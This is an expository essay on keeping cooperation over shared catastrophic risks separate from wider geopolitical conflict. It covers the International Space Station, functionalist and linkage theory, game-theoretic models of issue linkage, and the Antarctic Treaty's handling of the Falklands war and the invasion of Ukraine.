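# Keeping cooperation on catastrophic risks separate from wider geopolitical conflict

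## What separating risk cooperation from conflict means

States in open conflict sometimes continue to run joint projects, such as the International Space Station. On July 14, 2026, a Russian rocket carried two Russian cosmonauts and an American astronaut, Anil Menon, to the station for an eight-month stay. On October 1, an American spacecraft followed with a crew of four that, according to NASA's announcement, included the Russian cosmonaut Sergey Teteryatnikov. Throughout this period, Western governments had sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had sanctions on them.

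NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian state space corporation, trade seats so that at least one person from each country is always aboard the International Space Station, according to *New Russian-American Crew Arrives at ISS* (2026), an article on the news site SpacePolicyOnline. They do this because the station's Russian and American segments can't run without each other.

This arrangement is usually called compartmentalization. Two states in conflict over some issues compartmentalize when they keep cooperating on another and keep that cooperation out of their bargaining. A government that kept flying the other side's crews but used the flights as leverage whenever it wanted something would meet only the first condition.

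Much of the writing that uses the word "compartmentalisation" is about Russia. In *The fallacy of ‘compartmentalisation’*, Cornell (2016) applied it to Western leaders who isolated the areas where they agreed with Moscow from those where they didn't, an approach he thought had failed. The political scientists Öniş and Yılmaz (2015) applied it to Turkey and Russia, which kept their economic ties separate from their geopolitical rivalry. *Turkey and Russia in Syrian war* extends the idea to a single conflict in which the two governments both cooperated and clashed.

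Öniş and Yılmaz saw the two governments trying to avoid "negative spillover", in which a quarrel in one field damages cooperation in another. "Leak" is a handier word for this, because "spillover" has an older and more hopeful meaning, the spread of cooperation or trust from one issue to others. Cooperation on the space station has suffered a small leak of this kind. Crews kept flying, but when NASA head Jared Isaacman went to the July launch at the Baikonur cosmodrome in Kazakhstan, he was the first head of the agency to do so since October 2018. SpacePolicyOnline attributed the gap largely to the strained relationship between the United States and Russia.

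There is little sign that trust built on the International Space Station has spilled over into other projects. The Associated Press, in *US-Russian crew arrives at the International Space Station for 8-month mission* (2026), reported that plans for wider cooperation, including a possible Russian role in NASA's Artemis lunar programme, had fallen apart, and that Roscosmos had begun working with China on a lunar mission instead. A moon programme run by the same two agencies would be about the easiest place for that trust to spread.

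Linkage is the deliberate opposite of compartmentalization. A government links two issues when it makes cooperation on one depend on behaviour in the other, as a reward, as a threat or as part of a package. For example, the United States would be using linkage if it offered Russia a place in Artemis in return for a ceasefire, or threatened to stop carrying cosmonauts until Russia withdrew its troops. Hostility can also leak into a joint project without anyone deciding to bargain, for example through a cancelled visa or an unsympathetic budget committee.

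### Functionalism

The hope that technical cooperation will spread is called functionalism. Its founding text is *A Working Peace System*, which the British scholar David Mitrany published in 1943. Mitrany thought that planning for peace should start with particular jobs that no state could do well alone, such as running shipping or aviation, rather than with drafting constitutions. States would set up a joint agency for each job. As the agencies multiplied, people would come to depend on them, and the borders that states fight over would matter less.

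This leaves out much of the politics, including why a government that has agreed to share an aviation authority would agree to share anything else. Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, spent much of his career on that question. His first answer, drawn from the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, was that governments that pool one sector of their economies find they can't get the full benefit without pooling the next. He thought they would continue as long as the gains were visible and they would lose more by turning back than the recovered sovereignty was worth. He called this process spillover.

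His fuller statement is *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964). Ruggie (2008), introducing the reissue with three colleagues, breaks the process into steps. Leaders first set a new goal, as Jean Monnet did with his project for formal structures to tie post-war Germany to France. New procedures then draw political elites into the project and adjacent ones. The staff of the international body promote the idea, monitor members' performance and press for further commitments. Finally, the staff and outside groups find and enlist supporters whom nobody had counted on at the start. The theory rests on the claim that people become loyal to whoever performs a function for them, so moving the function can move their loyalty.

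Haas was more careful about this than his reputation suggests. He was reluctant to call the process irreversible, and by 1964 he knew that outside shocks, changes of leader and outbursts of nationalism could upset it. His own test case, the International Labour Organization, didn't go especially well either. It looked promising because it gives seats to trade unions and employers as well as to governments, and it did build up a meaningful body of labour law. But Haas concluded that it couldn't rise above the politics of its member governments, because labour, management and government wanted different things. They could agree only on what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services".

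The book that contains the most complete theory of spillover studies a case where spillover mostly failed. Haas also thought the better outcomes were very unlikely in orthodox diplomacy, whether bilateral or multilateral. When two rival governments negotiate directly, there is usually no independent secretariat to push the talks forward, and unions and firms have no seats of their own.

Stanley Hoffmann, Haas's long-standing opponent, doubted this machinery would have helped much. He separated the "low politics" of economic and social coordination from the "high politics" that states defend as a matter of sovereignty, and argued that success in the first would have little or no effect on the second. Haas replied that the line between them was much less clear than that, and that Europe could and would cross it.

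### Linking issues or keeping them apart

Functionalists ask how cooperation will change a relationship in the long run, but governments mostly have to decide whether a dispute over one issue should affect a deal on another. When Richard Nixon took office in 1969, he was convinced that such disputes had to affect other deals. In a letter that year, which the State Department printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, he wrote that "the great issues are fundamentally interrelated". He said he did not want to tie particular negotiating steps together artificially, but he believed that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another could not coexist for long. He thought earlier summits had produced a friendly "spirit" without any solid mutual interest beneath it, and that a crisis had followed each of them in less than a year.

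Linkage was a prediction about how the world works, but in practice it quickly became a tactic. Safire, who wrote speeches for Nixon, defined the tactic as demanding that progress on one front be linked with progress elsewhere. The Soviets seem to have noticed the ambiguity at once. After Nixon met the Soviet ambassador in February 1969, the American diplomat Malcolm Toon judged that Moscow was intrigued by the prospect of arms talks but "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage". According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Toon guessed that the Soviets feared Nixon would delay arms control until there was a settlement over Germany, as Eisenhower had.

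Events in 1972 gave some reason to doubt Nixon's prediction. That spring, he and Henry Kissinger were working out their response to a North Vietnamese offensive while preparing for a summit in Moscow, North Vietnam's main arms supplier. The summit went ahead in May while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam. It produced a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement on space cooperation that led to the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight three years later. Confrontation and cooperation did coexist, although a believer in linkage can say that the Soviets put up with the bombing because they wanted the treaties, which would mean that linkage worked. Nixon's "long" is vague, but cooperation on the space station has now continued for more than four years since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

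Half a century later, in June 2023, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made the opposite case. He said Washington was ready to discuss nuclear stability with Russia without preconditions and without waiting to settle their other disputes. He cited the Cold War as a precedent, when he said the superpowers had isolated nuclear risks from the rest of their disputes, though this is hard to reconcile with Nixon's approach. The PIR Center's *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), a Russian think tank's reply to Sullivan, dismissed the proposal as a bad idea. Like Cornell, the PIR Center thought separation had hurt its own side. Cornell objected that Western leaders had carved out areas of agreement with a government whose aims were fundamentally opposed to theirs, while the PIR Center objected that dividing security into baskets had ended with NATO close to Russia's borders.

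### Which way the boundary is open

The disagreement between Haas and Hoffmann matters to anyone who wants to insulate cooperation on a shared danger from wider conflict, because either view poses a problem. If Hoffmann was right that technical work and matters of war are separate, then insulation is easy, but the cooperation will never make the rivals less hostile. If Haas was right, trust can spread from the cooperation to the wider relationship, as functionalism requires, but it is hard to see why hostility couldn't spread the other way, which compartmentalization has to prevent.

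A boundary could in principle keep hostility out of risk cooperation and still let trust spread beyond it, because the two don't always spread in the same way. Hostility tends to arrive through orders from the top, such as sanctions or suspensions. Trust, if it spreads at all, spreads through people, such as an engineer who later advises a minister or an official who knows whom to call. A rule might block the orders without preventing these contacts. But the common ways of keeping orders out are a narrow agenda, technical staff and a ban on discussing anything else, and these also remove the contacts through which trust would have to spread. Whether any real arrangement has achieved both aims is an empirical question.

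### Why the question presses for catastrophic risks

Governments can usually recover what they lose by breaking off a joint project. Fisheries talks, for example, can resume when relations improve, but a pandemic or a nuclear accident could happen while relations are still bad. A disaster with a one per cent chance of happening in any given year has about an 18 per cent chance of happening during a twenty-year freeze in cooperation. For some dangers even this understates the problem, since two nuclear powers are most likely to misread each other in a crisis, when they are least inclined to talk.

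Governments often break off cooperation on shared risks when relations worsen. In 2014, when the G7 leaders met without Russia for the first time since 1998, Patrick and Bennett of the Council on Foreign Relations granted that suspending Russia over its annexation of Crimea was an obvious choice. But they also saw it as part of a dangerous trend, in which cooperation on global threats was faltering as tension rose. The trend continued after 2014. According to Asia Times, the United States withdrew from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and from the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. Russia suspended New START, the treaty capping long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe ended after that. The space station is one of the few joint efforts that remain.

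The survival of cooperation on the International Space Station offers limited reassurance. The station is a civilian project, whereas most of the cooperation that broke down was meant to lower the risk of war, which is high politics by any definition. States may also be tempted to use cooperation on a shared danger as leverage in other disputes, because the more the other side fears the disaster, the more it might concede to keep the cooperation going.

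### A test for the seal

It is easy to find cooperation between rivals and call it compartmentalized. Four questions help to tell whether it is:

1. Did a shock occur, meaning an event in the wider relationship, such as an invasion or new sanctions, that gave one side a reason to break off?
2. Did the work continue?
3. Did either side use the cooperation as leverage, whether or not the attempt succeeded?
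4. Did anything change outside the cooperation, for better or worse, because of it?

Many encouraging examples of cooperation don't show that it can be kept separate from wider conflict, because they have never been tested by a geopolitical shock. When cooperation does fail, the wider conflict isn't always the cause. The United States cited Russian violations when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. If that was the real reason, the treaty ended because of a dispute over its own terms, not because of the wider conflict.

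Cooperation can continue in full, at a lower level, or only on paper. Full continuation means that the partners still do the same work at about the same rate, as the crews of the International Space Station do. Often the work continues at a lower level. After the annexation of Crimea, the United States, Norway and Russia dropped their joint naval exercise, but naval commanders on both sides of the Norwegian–Russian sea boundary kept talking every week to avoid accidents. Arms control had shrunk in a similar way by the end of 2023, but the PIR Center noted that the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange official notifications, were still working without interruption. Cooperation survives only on paper when the treaty or forum still exists but nobody does anything under it. New START came close to this after February 2023. It stayed legally in force, but Russia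 suspended its participation while saying it would keep to the limits on warheads. For a catastrophic risk, cooperation at a lower level may be more valuable than it appears, because a working phone line can matter more than frequent meetings.

The fourth question is the hardest, because nobody can observe how American and Russian relations would have gone without a shared space station. The collapse of the Artemis plans is evidence against spillover, but relations might still have been worse without the station.

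Three arrangements have lasted long enough to be tested: the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which froze a dispute over territory; the International Space Station, where the United States and Russia physically need each other; and the Arctic Council, a forum of the eight Arctic states that leaves military security off its agenda. A much newer attempt is the talks on AI risk between the United States and China, which are at odds over trade, technology and Taiwan. The two governments agreed to the talks in November 2023 and first met for them in Geneva in May 2024.

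## When separate issues hold better than linked ones

A government that wants a deal on a shared danger to last can keep it separate from other issues, or link it to other deals so that breaking one breaks them all. Nixon favoured linking issues and Sullivan favoured separating them, both arguing mostly from history. Game theory gives a more exact answer, which depends on how much each side would gain by cheating and how much it cares about the future.

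### Cheating once and paying for it later

Suppose two rival states agree to tell each other about dangerous laboratory accidents. In each round, say a year, each state either keeps to the deal or secretly cheats. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff R, the reward for cooperating. If both cheat, each gets a smaller payoff, P. If only one cheats, it gets the largest payoff, T, for temptation, and the other gets the smallest.

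In a single round, this is the prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, although both would prefer R.

Repetition can make the deal hold, because a state that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose both states follow the harshest possible rule, which is to cooperate until the other side cheats and then never again. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. If rounds are a year apart, a government with a δ of 0.6 counts next year's payoff at 60 per cent of its full value and the following year's at 36 per cent. A government that expects to lose office soon probably has a low δ.

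Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1−δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

If a deal on a shared risk has T=4, R=3 and P=1, the threshold is (4−3)/(4−1), or 0.33, so even a rather impatient government will keep to it. If a trade deal between the same two states has T=7 and the same R and P, a government can gain more by cheating, perhaps by quietly subsidising its own exporters, and the threshold rises to (7−3)/(7−1), or 0.67.

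### Tying the two deals together

Suppose the two governments link the deals, so that cheating on either one ends both. A government that is going to cheat may as well cheat on both, since it will lose both. Cheating on both earns it 11 in that round and 2 in every later round, while keeping both deals earns it 6 per round. The threshold for the package is (11−6)/(11−2), or about 0.56.

A deal holds when the future loss from cheating is at least as large as the immediate gain. In the table, linkage saves the trade deal at δ=0.6, where it would have failed alone. At δ=0.5, the trade deal fails with or without linkage, and linkage makes the risk deal fail too, although it would have held alone.

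| Deal | Gain from cheating | Future loss at δ=0.6 | Future loss at δ=0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk alone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Trade alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Linked package | 5 | 6 | 4 |

At δ=0.6, the risk deal has 2 more units of deterrence than it needs and the trade deal is 1 unit short, so the surplus covers the gap. At δ=0.5, the surplus is only 1 unit and the gap is 2, so the surplus no longer covers it.

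The idea of linking issues comes from the study of cartels. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identified conditions under which firms that compete with each other in several markets find it easier to collude. Neubauer (1999) described the mechanism as exporting "slack enforcement power" from one market to another, which requires the markets or the firms to differ. If two issues are identical, linking them doubles every payoff but leaves the threshold for cooperation unchanged. Linking identical issues may still help players who are learning how to play. The simulations in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* showed that linking identical games increases the number of strategies that enforce full cooperation, so players are more likely to find one by chance.

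Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, applied the same reasoning to a government with promises to keep at home and abroad. If the government would also lose its own supporters' cooperation by breaking a treaty, surplus credibility at home can make up for a shortage abroad. She also found conditions under which a government does better to keep its domestic and foreign promises separate.

The basic model in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) counts against compartmentalization. With two countries and many issues, the best arrangement is one "grand international agreement" covering everything. Any rule that stops governments linking issues makes them worse off, because governments that are free to link can always choose not to, and a ban only takes away that option. Spagnolo had in mind the trade rules of the GATT, the predecessor of the World Trade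 Organization, which limited retaliation across issues.

If both governments knew that δ was 0.5, they would see that the package couldn't hold and would sign the risk deal alone. Linkage can destroy the risk deal when they misjudge each other, or when they link the deals at δ=0.6 and an election then brings in a less patient leader. Rivals are rather likely to make that kind of mistake.

Adding or removing an issue may also break a package. In *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, McGinnis (1986) proved that linkage can support cooperation on issues where it would be irrational if each were handled separately, but he called the result "often very brittle" for this reason. In the example above, suppose the two governments add a third deal with T=8, R=3 and P=1. The threshold for the package rises from 0.56 to 0.63, and at δ=0.6 all three deals fail. If they instead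 remove the risk deal, the trade deal fails.

*Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory in a laboratory. Each subject played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, one easy to cooperate in and one hard, either both with the same partner or each with a different one. According to the paper's online appendix, subjects could in theory sustain cooperation if the chance of another round was at least 11 per cent in the easy game, 52 per cent in the hard one, and 38 per cent in the two together. So when the chance was 50 per cent, subjects with a single partner could in theory cooperate in both games, while those with two partners could do so only in the easy one.

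Playing both games with a single partner did not raise the overall rate of cooperation. Subjects did link the games, and Montez, Laferrière and colleagues reported in the working-paper version that linking them helped subjects cooperate in both but made cooperation in just one less likely. The second effect matters more for a catastrophic risk, because compartmentalization is meant to preserve cooperation on that risk even when there is none on other issues.

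### When a crisis ends the package

So far a deal ends only when someone cheats on it. A package between rivals can also end because of a shock that has nothing to do with how well either side has kept its promises. Suppose that between any two rounds there is a probability q that a shock ends the linked package. The next round then counts for less, because the package may not be there to enjoy, and the condition becomes

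δ(1−q) ≥ 0.56.

At δ=0.6, a 5 per cent chance of a shock lowers the effective δ to 0.57, and the package just holds. A 10 per cent chance lowers it to 0.54, and the package fails immediately, before any shock arrives, because its future value is too low to stop either side from cheating. The sealed risk deal holds in both cases. It would be fairly safe from cheating even with a bad seal, because the chance of a shock ending it could reach 44 per cent a round before cheating became worthwhile.

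A package can meet the condition and still not last. If it has a 5 per cent chance of ending in each round, it has only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty rounds, even if nobody ever cheats.

The two governments might still prefer the linked package. With a 5 per cent chance of a shock and δ=0.6, it is worth about 9.3 more to each of them than no cooperation, while the sealed risk deal is worth 5 more. About 4.7 of the package's value comes from its risk half, so linkage gives them slightly less safety but much more trade. Other countries could reasonably object, since a catastrophe would harm them too and they would not benefit from the trade.

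Cooperation can also break down because one side mistakes bad luck for cheating. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, a US Federal Trade Commission paper, studied firms that can't tell whether sales have collapsed because demand fell or because a rival secretly cut its price. His simplest example has two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a slump that sets off a permanent price war. If the firms treat the markets separately, the chance that collusion collapses in both is 1 in 16, and the chance that it collapses in only one is 6 in 16. If they link the markets, so that a slump in either starts a war in both, every partial failure becomes a complete one. The chance of losing both then rises to 7 in 16, while the chance that both survive stays at 9 in 16.

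Thomas admitted that these strategies were too simple, and linkage does better in his fuller model. Firms can punish less when one market goes bad and more when both do. Linking markets this way can raise profits in a market where collusion could survive alone, even if collusion could never survive alone in the other. But a market that is steady by itself may lose from a link to one with too many slumps, even when adding up the incentives suggests that linking would help. The equivalent for states would be tying a deal that inspectors can check reliably to one where the two sides argue about violations every year.

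### What the model omits

The least realistic assumption is probably that retaliation would be permanent. If one government cheats on a deal to prevent pandemics, the other can punish it only by giving up some of its own protection. Both would have strong reasons to repair the deal, and each knows it, so the threat to end cooperation forever isn't very believable. That weakens both a separate risk deal and a package that relies on the risk deal for deterrence.

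The risk deal in the example is also the one that is easy to sustain. That is plausible for accident reports, since a state gains little by hiding an accident, but much less plausible for a limit on a weapon that could decide a war. If the labels in the table were swapped, the risk deal would fail on its own at δ=0.6 and would hold only if linked to the trade deal. The case for separation is therefore strongest for deals where neither side is much tempted to cheat, which are also the deals that require the least from governments.

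The payoffs in the example are added together, which assumes that cheating on one issue doesn't change the value of cheating on the other. In practice it may. A state that hides missiles gains more if it also blocks inspections. Spagnolo called such issues complements, and they gave him one exception to his argument for a grand agreement. If a government hands each issue to a separate agency that can't coordinate its cheating with the others, the gain from cheating on everything at once disappears. Linkage can harm cooperation if it would make that delegation impossible and the issues have about the same deterrence to spare. He thought a law requiring parliament to debate and approve any change to the agency's mandate would be enough to make the delegation credible. This is a rare argument for separating issues that comes from a theory usually used to support linkage, and it depends on domestic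 institutions that not every rival has.

Linkage can also help when more cooperation on one issue makes governments want more on the other. The economist Limao found that, under this condition, tying trade to environmental or labour standards can raise cooperation on both. When governments value the issues independently, as in the example here, linkage only moves enforcement from one issue to the other.

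The model also starts after the two sides have agreed on terms. Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to bargain over which deal to make before they face the problem of enforcing it. Patience helps with enforcement but may make a deal harder to reach, because a government that expects to live with the terms for decades has good reason to hold out for better ones.

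### Packages and side payments

Linking two issues at the bargaining stage can create deals that neither issue would produce alone. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known attempts at linkage came from governments trying to use their power on one issue to get their way on others, but argued that linkage could also work like ordinary trade. If a pollution treaty helps country A and slightly hurts country B, while a fisheries treaty does the reverse, neither can pass alone, but both can pass together because each serves as a side payment for the other.

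Sebenius stressed in 1983 that negotiators change the list of issues as they go along, adding some to bring in reluctant parties. In 1980, Ernst Haas had distinguished "tactical" linkage, in which negotiators tie unrelated issues together for leverage, from "substantive" linkage, in which they come to believe that the issues belong together. Once the leverage has gone, a government has little reason to stay in a tactical package.

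Packages are also harder to negotiate, a point that Carraro and Marchiori (2004) credit to Tollison, Willett and Sebenius in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*. The economists Horn and Mavroidis gave an example. If trade and the environment each have four possible outcomes, negotiators have to consider four in each of two separate negotiations, but sixteen combinations in a joint one.

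The economist William Nordhaus's climate club is probably the most relevant proposal for dealing with a global danger. Its members would cut emissions and put tariffs on imports from countries that stayed out. In his 2015 simulations, no stable coalition made efficient cuts without trade penalties, but small penalties were enough to produce a large coalition. The penalties work because a country outside the club would otherwise benefit from the cuts without contributing, and because members can penalize it without giving up their own cuts. Two rivals that already have heavy tariffs on each other have less ability to apply further pressure this way.

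Even so, most governments keep their agreements separate. Vaaßen's master's dissertation, *The scope of international agreements* (2022), tries to explain why by extending a model by Van Long and colleagues. In that model, two countries sign agreements before they know how popular each part will be at home, and a country that has signed a package can't leave only half of it. If one part turns out to be worth 2 to a government and the other minus 3, the government leaves both and loses the good part. With separate agreements, it would keep the good part and drop the other. The two sides can't renegotiate, because each government alone knows how its voters feel and has an incentive to exaggerate its losses.

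The package helps in the opposite case. A government will keep to a part that leaves it 2 worse off, and that its partner may value, if breaking it would also mean losing a part worth 3. Van Long and colleagues found that linkage is worthwhile only under three specific conditions. Vaaßen added shocks that hit both countries together, such as a worldwide turn to protectionism, which she found make linkage even less attractive. Her result fits the earlier arithmetic, although she modelled which agreements governments choose to sign rather than whether they later cheat.

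### Evidence from European alliances

Researchers found these claims hard to test because archives and databases record signed treaties but omit most failed negotiations. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work*, searched published histories of European diplomacy for failed alliance talks and combined them with an existing database of alliances that states formed. He then tested whether an offer of trade cooperation made an alliance more likely. States usually negotiate trade and alliances separately, so a government that negotiates them together has chosen to link them.

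Poast paired each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that didn't, matching them on factors such as the size of the smallest army involved and the number of states taking part. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. But historians may have failed to record some offers made in unsuccessful talks, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. After allowing for this, Poast put the effect at 23 points at most.

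That would still be a large effect, but it rests on few cases. When Poast extended the data back to 1815, he had 308 negotiations, of which 181 produced an alliance. Only 20 included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers were about trade. Matching also can't rule out that governments offered trade when they already sensed a deal was close.

Poast found that from 1815 to 1859, a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he warned that the sample was very small. He suggests this was because European governments did not value free trade much until Britain and France signed their treaty of 1860. In 1816, for example, Britain would help Spain put down colonial rebellions only if Spain opened the colonies to trade, and Spain refused. If he is right, linking an issue that the other side doesn't care about can be worse than not linking.

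In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast also studied whether linked alliances lasted. He looked at buffer states, which allies are reluctant to defend because they lie between two countries that have recently fought. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often. Some evidence from trade talks also supports linkage. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, and found that the talks opened agricultural markets further when the negotiating setting tied farming to other sectors.

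This is fairly good evidence that linkage can help close a deal, but much weaker evidence about linkage between rivals who face a shared danger. The governments Poast studied were considering fighting on the same side, and they used trade mostly as a reward. None threatened to abandon protection against a common disaster unless it got its way on tariffs.

### Who pays to keep the talks going

Linking issues gives leverage to whichever rival values the risk talks less. Suppose the talks are worth 10 to state A and 2 to state B. If the states keep the talks separate, each gets its benefit. If they link the talks to other issues, B can threaten to walk out unless A gives way in a border dispute. If B walked out, it would lose only 2, while A would lose 10. A could make the same threat, but carrying it out would hurt A more than B.

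In the mathematician John Nash's standard solution to such problems, two equally skilled bargainers split the total gain evenly. The total here is 12, so each should end up with 6, which requires A to make concessions worth 4. A makes them to get talks that both sides wanted anyway. In 1969, the Soviets seem to have feared having to make concessions of this kind over Germany. In talks on AI risk, the concession might be looser controls on the sale of advanced chips.

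The payment also changes how governments behave before the talks begin. A government that takes the danger seriously has a reason to hide its concern, and its rival has a reason to seem indifferent. If both act indifferent, each may wait for the other to make an offer, and the talks may never start. Public warnings and spending on prevention also become awkward because they reveal how much a government would pay.

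Keeping the talks separate removes this problem only if both sides gain from them. Suppose B would lose 1 by taking part, perhaps because it would have to reveal how its laboratories work. Separate talks would then never happen, but a package in which A gave B something worth between 1 and 10 would leave both better off. This is the mutually beneficial exchange that Tollison and Willett had in mind, and it is the best argument for linkage on a shared danger. It looks much like extortion, since in both cases A makes concessions and B stays in the talks. The difference is whether B would have stayed without the concessions, which A usually can't tell.

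A can't keep the talks separate by itself, either. It can announce that it will never give in to B's demands, but with 10 at stake B may not believe it, and B can refuse the separation by continuing to make demands. A is safer if B would lose more than 2 by leaving, for instance because B can't do part of the joint work alone.

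## The Antarctic Treaty: a dispute set aside by law

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America, and by the 1950s the dispute was becoming dangerous. In 1952, an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of British men who were landing supplies there. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but both reserved the right to make them later.

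In December 1959, these nine countries signed the Antarctic Treaty together with Belgium, Japan and South Africa. It came into force in June 1961 and covers everything south of 60° South. The signatories agreed on rules that would let them work there without deciding who owned what.

### What Article IV does

The treaty's text, which the United Nations published as *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), has fourteen articles, and most of the others would be hard to accept without Article IV. Its first paragraph protects every legal position that existed in 1959:

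- A country that had already claimed territory doesn't give up the claim by signing.
- A country that had grounds for a claim but hadn't made one, such as the Soviet Union, doesn't lose or weaken those grounds.
- A country that refuses to recognise other countries' claims can go on refusing.

Britain could therefore sign alongside Argentina without giving up any of its claim to the Peninsula, and the Soviet Union could sign without recognising either country's claim.

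Under the second paragraph of Article IV, nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support a claim, count against one or create new rights of sovereignty. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A state normally strengthens its title to remote land by behaving like the owner, for example by building bases and appointing magistrates. Its rivals then have to protest or build bases of their own, in case silence looks like consent. Under Article IV, a new base gives no legal advantage, so rivals don't need to respond to it.

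In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this lowers the temptation to cheat. Even a fairly impatient government then has reason to keep to the deal, without the claimants having to trust each other more than before.

The weak point is the phrase "while the present Treaty is in force", which occurs twice in that paragraph. A government that expects the treaty to collapse has a good reason to build stations now, so that it is already there when the freeze ends. The drafters made collapse less likely by making withdrawal slow. Since 1991, any country with a vote has been able to call a conference to review the treaty. If a majority there approves an amendment and it hasn't come into force two years later, a country may give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect two years after that. A country that planned to leave this way and claim territory would give the others at least four years'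 warning.

### Bans, inspection and consensus

Article IV takes away the reward for seizing land, but a country might also fear that a rival would attack it from Antarctica. Article I therefore bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Countries can still send soldiers and military equipment to Antarctica for research or other peaceful purposes.

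The treaty backs these bans with inspections, because a country could otherwise hide a missile site under the ice. Article VII lets the voting countries appoint observers, who may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect any station, as well as ships and aircraft where they load and unload. Every country must also give notice of its expeditions and of any military personnel it sends. Countries still carry out these inspections. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), issued after that year's treaty meeting in Hiroshima, lists Russian and Chinese stations among those that the United States inspected in January 2026.

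Policing could have restarted the sovereignty dispute too. If an Australian officer arrested a Soviet scientist in the sector Australia claims, he would be using a power that the Soviet Union said he didn't have. Under Article VIII, observers, scientists on exchange and their staff answer only to their own country's courts. The drafters didn't find a rule for everyone else, so countries that disagree about jurisdiction have to consult each other.

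Finally, a measure takes effect only when all the voting countries, which the treaty calls consultative parties, approve it. The twelve original signatories have permanent seats, and others qualify by doing substantial scientific research in Antarctica. The treaty now has 58 parties, of which 29 are consultative. Because each of these 29 can block a decision, a majority can't override a claimant's position. The treaty also has no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia, which inherited the Soviet seat, can't lose it over something it does in Europe.

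### Britain and Argentina in 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and its forces there surrendered on 14 June. During the war, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which the treaty countries had created to manage fishing in the Southern Ocean, held its first meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, from 25 May to 11 June. CCAMLR's *Rapport de la premiere reunion de la Commission* (1982) lists delegations from both Britain and Argentina. On the day the meeting opened, Argentine aircraft sank the British destroyer HMS *Coventry*. On 28 May, as British paratroopers fought for the settlement of Goose Green, Argentina deposited its ratification of the convention that had set up the commission.

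Three of the six Argentines in Hobart worked for their foreign ministry's "Antarctic and Malvinas Directorate", Malvinas being the Argentine name for the Falklands. They spent two and a half weeks in meetings with a British delegation while the two countries fought over the islands. Both delegations joined the others in adopting rules of procedure, approving budgets for two years and appointing an executive secretary. The report records arguments about matters such as observers and whether the European Economic Community could be a member. It doesn't mention the war, and the closest it comes is a remark in the Australian minister's welcome about cooperation in often difficult times.

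The commission's scientists met separately in the last week. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the First Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (1982), Argentina and Britain each sent two people, described their research and said they were willing to share their data.

Three days after the Hobart meeting ended, on the day of the Argentine surrender, the treaty countries began talks in Wellington on mining Antarctic minerals. This was a much more sensitive subject, because whoever licenses a mine is acting as the owner of the land. Argentina submitted a paper on the legal nature of Antarctic ice, and John Heap, who had led the British delegation in Hobart, wrote up a discussion the delegates had about the environment. A British minister later told Parliament that the session had adopted a report (Hansard, *Antarctica mineral regime*). Argentina and Britain also both attended CCAMLR's second meeting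 in August 1983 (CCAMLR, 1983). The minerals talks ended in consensus in 1988.

The war was a real shock, but the work continued in full, and neither side seems to have used its seat as leverage. However, the Falklands lie well north of 60° South, so the fighting never reached the treaty area, and much of the delegates' work in Hobart was administrative. Setting catch limits would have been a harder test. On the other hand, CCAMLR's waters extend further north than the treaty's and include those around South Georgia, which Argentina had seized in April and Britain had retaken within the month.

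Both governments also had a selfish reason to attend. The meetings were about to produce rules for fish and minerals in an area both countries claimed, and a country that stayed away would have let its enemy help write those rules in its absence. Article IV made attendance safe because meeting with a rival claimant did not weaken a country's own claim.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

The next war between two consultative parties, Russia and Ukraine, began in February 2022. Elizabeth Buchanan, writing for Australia's Lowy Institute that spring, asked how the annual treaty meeting, due in Berlin in May, could reach consensus while the two were at war. The other members of the Arctic Council had just stopped meeting with Russia. She warned that isolating Russia in the same way in Antarctica would probably do irreparable damage, and that the era of "Antarctic exceptionalism", the idea that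 Antarctic cooperation continues regardless of events elsewhere, might soon end.

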